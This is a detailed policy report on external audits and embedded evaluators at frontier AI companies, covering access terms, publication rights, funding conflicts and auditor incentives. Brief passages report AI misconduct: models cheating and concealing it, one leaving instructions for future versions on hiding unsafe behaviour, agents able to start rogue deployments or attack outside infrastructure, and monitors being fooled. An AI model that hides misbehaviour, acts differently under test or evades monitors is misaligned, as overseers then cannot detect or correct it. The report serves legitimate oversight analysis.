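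### METR's audit of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR examined each company's internal use of AI over one month, instead of testing a single model before release.

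Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about what the model could do and how staff used and monitored it. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It collected incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this much harder, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately.

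METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July was consistent with this warning, although it began in a security test rather than in ordinary work.

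The companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, when some of its reports needed a company's approval.

METR also disclosed its concessions. Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth saw its private report and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good relations with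 the companies influenced these choices. METR stands by its findings, and nothing in the concessions suggests they are wrong, but readers cannot tell which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

### Secrecy, security and cost

AI companies resist deep access mainly because an auditor could learn or leak their trade secrets. Withholding the weights does not remove this risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people who could only query a model have extracted its training data and trained cheaper models on its answers.

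Brundage and colleagues reply that companies in other industries already show outsiders sensitive material. Before a merger, for example, a separate team may read confidential files in a closed environment and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly read logs on a company computer and leave with only her counts and conclusions. Secure hardware can also hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

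Audits also create a security risk, because someone could steal the weights or a list of the company's weak points from a careless auditor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That count doesn't show how often auditors cause incidents, so it shows only that the risk is real. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting auditors, recording which files they open, and giving each person only part of the material. Auditors may also find security holes that the company missed.

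A company could avoid the risk by letting no outsider test a model before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that evaluators would then have to test the public version, whose safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the proposal's many authors work for evaluators that would get more work if companies adopted it. An audit also takes staff time, because engineers have to answer questions and lawyers have to check what the auditor sees. Some of the expense and work is the same for a company of any size, so it is hardest on small developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company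 save money by appointing one contact person, reviewing itself first, or starting with a simpler review, though the last option brings back the problem of a narrow scope.

Suppose an audit costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of catching a serious fault that the company would otherwise have missed. It pays for itself only if the fault would have cost the company more than $20 million. If most of the damage would fall on other people, the company may turn down an audit even when its value to them would be well above its price.

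## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works among the AI company's staff but is employed by another organisation, so the company can't promote her, cut her salary or give her shares. An auditor usually works through questions agreed with the company in advance, whereas an embedded evaluator can ask about things she learns of after she arrives. Supporters hope that she will find nearly as many faults as a safety engineer would and report them nearly as freely as a university researcher would.

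An evaluator embedded in the company can learn of problems that one testing the model from another city may miss. If an engineer mentioned at lunch that a monitoring tool behaved oddly in March, the embedded evaluator could open the March logs that afternoon, ask a second engineer what went wrong, and describe the problem in a report that the company can't rewrite. To do this, she needs permission to talk to anyone, open records that nobody selected for her, and publish what she learns. AI companies granted these permissions very unevenly in 2026.

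### The September pledges

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked every leading AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess *alignment*, meaning whether an AI model does what its developers intend. He wanted the team to examine the training process as well as the finished models, so that it could check the company's claims about its own practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

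Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down together. Each would need to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement, and he sees outside evaluators as a way to do this.

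Altman replied the same day that giving evaluators "employee-like access is a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He promised more details soon, but in his short post he did not define the access or mention whether it would be permanent or whether evaluators could publish their findings. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. OpenAI also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Ordinary audits work this way, but setting the scope in advance fits poorly with the idea of an outsider who can follow up whatever she notices.

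### What employee-level access would include

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It said that, unlike other outsiders, these evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees.

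Critics of OpenAI's later agreements had a similar list in mind. In an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's website, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues is hardly an employee. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, contrasted employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job". An employee with a company account can look up an old discussion, notice something unexpected and change her plans for the week, which an evaluator can't do if her contract limits her to one question and one set of files, however sensitive those files are.

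AI companies may keep customers' data and the design of the next model from most of their own staff. Anthropic's comparison with its risk-assessment teams is therefore more useful than the word "employee", because outsiders can then tell which employees the company means. But if executives hide something from the company's risk team, an evaluator with the same access may miss it too.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

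OpenAI had already tried embedding outside evaluators on a small scale before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

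OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether a passage was short because the evaluators had little to say or because OpenAI had removed most of it. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

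The evaluators probably had a much higher detection rate, d, in the pilot than they would have had testing from outside. Their reporting rate, r, may have been close to 1 for reports to OpenAI's managers and much lower for reports to anyone else.

### The October negotiations over publication

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks. They said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised the opposite three weeks before. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, at least towards some evaluators.

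Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally does, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Evaluators in the summer pilot did not have the right to disclose this.

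The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. One of the sources said the two sides had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable because a few companies compete closely and the same handful of nonprofits evaluate most of them.

But a trade secret can also be evidence about safety, as in the dispute over the researchers OpenAI dismissed. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so such a clause lets a company stop her from publishing most of her evidence, even if it claims no right to approve her conclusions.

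### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. The two sides fixed those categories in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

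The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies. According to Clubic, the company generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal approval. METR has also separated the six embedded evaluators from its other staff, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six see.

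METR has the highest of three tiers of access. An evaluator on the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator on the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge. METR has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

SecureBio began on the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Accenture also had limited rights, and its work was at an early stage. So by mid-October the September promise of publication without editorial control applied in full to only one evaluator. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason not to annoy the company that decides,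 though the company may have good reasons to start slowly with an organisation it doesn't know.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its November agreement. Mowshowitz covers Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire by quoting at length from OpenAI's announcement of 16 November and Apollo's summary. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some of Apollo's conditions.

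In the table, a *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. *Reinforcement learning* is a phase of training in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, and *reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task properly. A dash means that press coverage gives no details on that term.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
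| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's inner workings reveal during training? |
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
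| Staff | Six people | — | An on-site team of unstated size | Researchers who study models' inner workings |
| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training code and data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | The internals of models in training |
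| Approval of evaluators | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Access to employees | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names | — | Not mentioned in its published terms | — |
| Payment | — | — | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information |
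| Appeals | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | — |
| Audience | The public, in two reports | The public | The public; the committee gets the full version | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; the public gets some findings |

Although the assessment addresses a narrow question, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring.

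Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found a serious fault in that model, the Safety and Security Committee would learn of it but the public would not, so r for the public would be zero under the contract. This restriction matters because a company can use a model on its own code and experiments for months before releasing it, or never release it.

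Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints, because Transluce negotiated the terms and had reason to present them well. OpenAI described the agreements as "deep access" and linked them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made four good choices and plausibly met the accord's terms, but had fallen well short of what Altman promised.

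OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Attestation and the right to disclose limits

Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

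Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two days in September. Apollo could search the monitoring records for a gap. If it finds one, it can publish that finding, subject to redaction. If the records for those days are missing or outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI, which might confirm the story, correct it or decline to answer.

There are sensible reasons for this rule. The engineer may have misremembered the month or heard about it secondhand, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a remark in a corridor. The rule also gives OpenAI a chance to correct a mistake before newspapers report it.

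The drawback is that Apollo needs OpenAI's help to publish the facts that are hardest to find elsewhere. Suppose Apollo learns of ten serious faults, six from records and four only from conversations. If OpenAI confirms one of the four and Apollo finds documents for another, the public hears about eight, and r is 0.8. For the other two, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is still useful because they will know not to treat the report as clean.

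Attestation may also discourage employees from talking. To request it, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. Infobae reported that Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and must keep a record of formal conversations. The list of possible sources could therefore be short. This risk is an inference from the terms, and nobody has reported a case. But OpenAI dismissed three researchers that autumn over their handling of sensitive information, and their colleagues will probably think of the risk.

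The main improvement on the summer pilot is that evaluators can disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' group, which should make them easier to compare with those of other assessments. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. These disclosures let readers see when d was low and put less weight on a reassuring conclusion, though they don't raise d itself.

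The day before Anthropic announced their agreement, METR had proposed similar terms for all developers. Reuters reported that METR wanted them to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's terms for Apollo meet the request for openness fairly well, but not the one for private interviews.

### The December dispute over Apollo's access

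Apollo used its freedom to complain within three weeks of the announcement, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Infobae, relaying a TechCrunch report of 4 December, also reports that outside experts thought this limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models act as their developers intend.

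Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae reports that Chen also said Apollo can ask for more access. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* attributes that remark to Meinke, but neither article suggests that the two men disagree about it.

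Both descriptions may be accurate. The disputed training run is the reinforcement learning phase, which can be just one part of one model's training and still produce more transcripts than six people could read in four months. Even a very large sample from that phase gives little evidence about anything outside it. Apollo agreed to assess four claims about *subversion* (attempts by a model to work secretly against its developers), and each claim needs different evidence.

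| Claim | What Apollo would need | What a single reinforcement learning run could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Data and rewards from every phase of training | Whether that phase rewarded it |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Freedom to test several models, including finished ones | How checkpoints from that run behave |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of the staff's work with the models | Almost nothing |
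| OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Reasoning and monitors from training and internal use | Whether the monitors work during that run |

If Meinke is right, the claim about internal use is weakened the most. In November, OpenAI had said that Apollo would receive selected models, both released and unreleased, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Chen's description sounds closer to METR's agreed scope. But Apollo's assessment has two stages, and its agreement limits access to particular models, claims and periods, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one run and add others later.

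Nightingale took Apollo's side. Its researchers wrote in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little for what it has to check. They predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale's founder had criticised the agreements from the start, so Nightingale already had a view, but the prediction is specific enough to check against Apollo's reports.

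Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement is wrong. METR, Goodfire and Transluce either declined to comment or did not reply to TechCrunch. According to El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee said that the disputed part is the whole training run of an upcoming frontier model. That claim is unconfirmed and doesn't fit well with the description of the run as a reinforcement learning phase. As of early December, talks about access were continuing and Apollo had not announced a date for its final report.

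The quarrel provides some evidence about r. Apollo publicly criticised a powerful partner at the start of a four-month project, which a captured or frightened evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Meinke was complaining about access, before Apollo had any findings to report. Chen's reply also suggests that OpenAI considers it bad manners to complain publicly during negotiations, and the next evaluator will know that.

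### Whether embedding imports the pressures on insiders

An embedded evaluator is free of the strongest pressures on a company's own safety engineer, though she still faces others. She doesn't depend on the company for her salary, and she would still have a job if it ended her placement.

An escort like those in the summer pilot can stop an evaluator from photographing secret designs, but the escort's presence may also make employees keep to the company's official account.

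OpenAI's choice of contacts for Apollo has a similar effect. NPR reported that if an employee outside the authorised group approaches the embedded assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company says assessors can ask to speak to additional people, but they may never have heard of the employee with the most awkward information. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, so an employee there can approach METR first. Both kinds of restriction lower d because they limit what evaluators hear about and can therefore investigate.

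Evaluators' hope of renewed access mainly lowers r. Transluce wants a broader assessment in 2027, SecureBio may receive more access after its review, and Apollo called its pilot a first step towards wider rights. In each case, the company decides. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody spells it out. Similarly, METR and Redwood have acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stand by the findings. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since a company that never invites anyone again will have no outside evaluators, but it may soften harsh criticism as much as self-interest would.

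A rule against working for two AI companies at once would protect secrets, but it would make an evaluator more dependent on its host, because the evaluator would lose all its embedded work if that host ended the arrangement. Anthropic's approach of withholding the architecture and separating the METR teams lets METR work with other companies, but leaves a gap in what METR can see.

How long evaluators stay also affects their independence. Six weeks is probably too short for Transluce's staff to absorb OpenAI's outlook, but they start work knowing that the next agreement hasn't been settled. A permanent team worries less about the next contract but has far more time to make friends at the company. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank regulators rotate senior supervisors to reduce the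 risk of capture, and METR could likewise replace some of its six people every year or two. A more basic difference is that an AI company that embeds evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, while a bank can't do that with its examiners. This is one reason Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

### What evaluators at a distance never see

Evaluators who stay outside avoid the escorts and the friendships, but they depend heavily on what a company tells them. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. Across these incidents and METR's own observations, the model cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and that the company had shared them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies.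 That inference is reasonable but limited, because METR was judging the monitoring by what it had caught, and nobody outside OpenAI could count the incidents that the monitoring had missed or that the company had withheld.

Some behaviour appears only in training. According to UA.News, OpenAI published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself on how to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who received the finished model could have questioned it for weeks without learning this. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI also showed that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Records of a model's ordinary work are less vulnerable to this problem than tests are, but companies seldom let those records leave the company.

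Timing is also a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could in principle have repeated the test on the day the company settled on that version, if her agreement allowed it.

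Whether embedding is worth its drawbacks depends on how much it reduces reporting. In the earlier example, more access raised the outsider's d from 0.5 to 0.8 and cut the chance of a fault after her clean report from 11.6% to 5.7%, but only because she still reported 95% of her findings (r = 0.95). If escorts, attestation and hopes of renewal cut r to 0.8, the remaining risk is 8.3%, still clearly below 11.6%. At r = 0.6 it is 11.5%, so the public gains almost nothing from her access. The company still gains a good deal, because its managers hear about everything she finds.

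These rates are invented, but an agreement's terms give some idea of which case applies. METR's right at Anthropic to publish without a veto and to challenge redactions should keep r fairly high, although the agreement is too recent for anyone to have seen how it works when findings are bad. Under the summer pilot's terms, r for the public could easily have been below 0.6. Apollo's and Transluce's agreements with OpenAI probably fall in between, except that Transluce can't tell the public anything about internal-only models.

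## Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can reward a mild report by hiring the auditor again, or avoid a harsh report by choosing a more lenient auditor in the first place.

A fee does little harm by itself. If a company pays an auditor in full before she starts and will never deal with her again, she loses nothing by reporting a fault. The danger comes from rewards that depend on what she finds, which contracts seldom mention. Suppose she earns a $200,000 profit on each audit and expects four more contracts if the company likes her first report. B is then $800,000 in the earlier condition for hiding a finding (B > R + qL). If she has a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost her $5 million in lost business, the expected penalty is $500,000, so she gains by keeping quiet. If her firm also earns a $3 million profit from consulting for the company,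 B rises to $3.8 million.

Owning shares in an AI company or hoping for a job there has the same effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some skilled assessors will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. An assessor may therefore have a stake in her former employer even if she would gladly give it up.

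An unpaid evaluator may still need the company's permission to test its next model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was unpaid when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

The choice of auditor matters even if every candidate is honest, because honest auditors differ in skill and strictness. Suppose that auditors on average find and report 60% of serious faults, but the most lenient one only 30%, and that there is a 20% chance of a serious fault before the audit. A clean report from an auditor picked at random leaves a 9.1% chance of a fault. If the company picks the most lenient auditor, a clean report leaves a 14.9% chance.

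### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these pressures comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

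The court had foreseen some of the danger, so auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

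Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, left the rest under the old one, and followed both groups for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
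- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

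Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust, but the re-checks found 59% of the plants above it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The re-checks found only 19% in that band.

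Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

These figures give a rough value for dr, the share of faults that an overseer both finds and reports. Under the old system, 44% of readings were over the limit when re-checked, and auditors had passed about two-thirds of those, so dr was about 0.35. Under the new system, dr was about 0.86. About 34% of the readings that auditors passed were wrong under the old system, compared with 8% under the new one. We can't separate d from r in this experiment, because an auditor who invents a reading may not know whether the plant is breaking the law.

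About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This may be because the regulator seldom closed plants slightly over the limit but often cut off power to those far above it. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

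Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They suspect that some would not work alone. Paying auditors centrally without assigning them to plants would still let plants shop for a lenient one, and an auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could simply keep the extra money.

There is tentative evidence that two parts of the new system, the bonus for accuracy and the re-checks, each helped. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one when the bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after an unexpected re-check there.

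AI companies can't copy the whole arrangement, because a company or fund that paid evaluators for accuracy would first need a reliable way to measure it. A regulator can tell which engineers are accurate because two who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. But evaluators who test the same AI model may disagree because they used different prompts, and none of their results may predict how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from such tests beyond the specific settings in which researchers run them.

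The false reports in Gujarat also seem to have been largely deliberate, and they fell once auditors had a financial incentive to report honestly. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, bias persisted even when participants were paid a small amount for accuracy. AI evaluators often have to interpret ambiguous evidence, so changing who pays them may help less than it did in Gujarat.

### Credit ratings and Enron

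Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the *issuer-pays* model, the borrower pays for its own rating, while in the *investor-pays* model, potential lenders pay. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

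A difference in the two agencies' methods would not easily explain why the gap grew with the value of the client. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams' ratings of bundled debts within a single agency. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Some staff at an agency can therefore see a problem while the colleagues closest to the customer give a less accurate judgment.

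The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold consulting to the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the consulting brought in millions of dollars, and Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. One scandal doesn't show how often consulting fees distort audits, and Andersen might have wanted to keep the audit fee even without the consulting work. After Enron collapsed, the United States restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, and created a body to supervise the auditors of public companies. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the proposal did not become law.

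### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose a partner with a similar conflict. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation.

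Accenture and Anthropic were already selling AI services together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large organisations adopt Claude. Fudzilla reported that the group would include 30,000 Accenture staff trained to use Claude and would start with heavily regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare. In Anthropic's announcement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the partnership would help clients move from experimenting with AI to using it throughout their businesses.

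The researchers' open letter came out on the same day as the evaluation deal and called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", AFP reported. The deal meets the letter's condition on ownership, because Anthropic doesn't own or govern Accenture. It appears to fail the condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company. A flat fee would meet the condition that payment not depend on the findings, but Accenture could still lose money by reporting a serious fault, because customers might then hesitate to buy its Claude services even if Anthropic welcomed the finding. In this respect its conflict is worse than Andersen's, which came from Enron's power to end Andersen's consulting contracts.

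Anthropic said it was paying for the evaluation directly because the work was too important and urgent to wait, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the gap between what the company recommends and what it is doing. The gap alone doesn't show bad faith, because nobody had yet set up a shared fund for embedded evaluation.

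Urgency justifies the payment better than it justifies the choice of Accenture, because Anthropic could have paid a firm it did no other business with. Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI informs its approach to safety. That is plausible, but Accenture gets some of that knowledge by selling AI services. Another large consulting firm might have had just as many conflicts, since Anthropic also lists Deloitte and PwC as partners. A small nonprofit would have had fewer commercial ties but also fewer staff.

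Accenture has some protection against pressure because it is a large firm with many clients and would survive losing Anthropic. The deal is also non-exclusive, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. Accenture could further protect Faculty's evaluators by not letting anyone who sells Claude decide their pay or promotion. No evidence has emerged that Accenture has softened a finding, but if Faculty issues a reassuring report, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is reassuring because the models are safe or because Accenture values the partnership.

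### Evaluators who decline the fee

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and in September 2026 Anthropic was in talks with it about embedded work that METR would fund itself. Anthropic would then have no fee to threaten to withhold, but METR needs donors instead. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would gain from a favourable report, and one who gives money out of fear of AI might prefer an alarming one. METR's staff could tell what either donor wanted without being told. Critics of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff worry about this kind of influence, which a rule on fees wouldn't stop.

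Transluce also declined payment for its OpenAI pilot, though its staff need the computing power, devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. Transluce has a published policy on its independence, but OpenAI screens the people it sends, including for conflicts of interest, so the company under review has a say in whether its reviewers are independent enough. OpenAI has a good reason to exclude someone who also works for a rival, but it could also use the screening to exclude a persistent critic. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

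Nonprofits may not be able to do all the work this way. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to support a large group of assessors. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, their second-lowest level, auditing ten developers twice a year would cost at least $20 million a year. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the evaluators need "a viable business model".

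### Remedies and the ties they cut

No single remedy removes every way in which a company can influence its auditor.

| Remedy | Tie it cuts or weakens | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly; it warns readers about ties | Reward the auditor openly |
| Cooling-off period | Hoped-for jobs; loyalty to a former employer | Offer more contracts |
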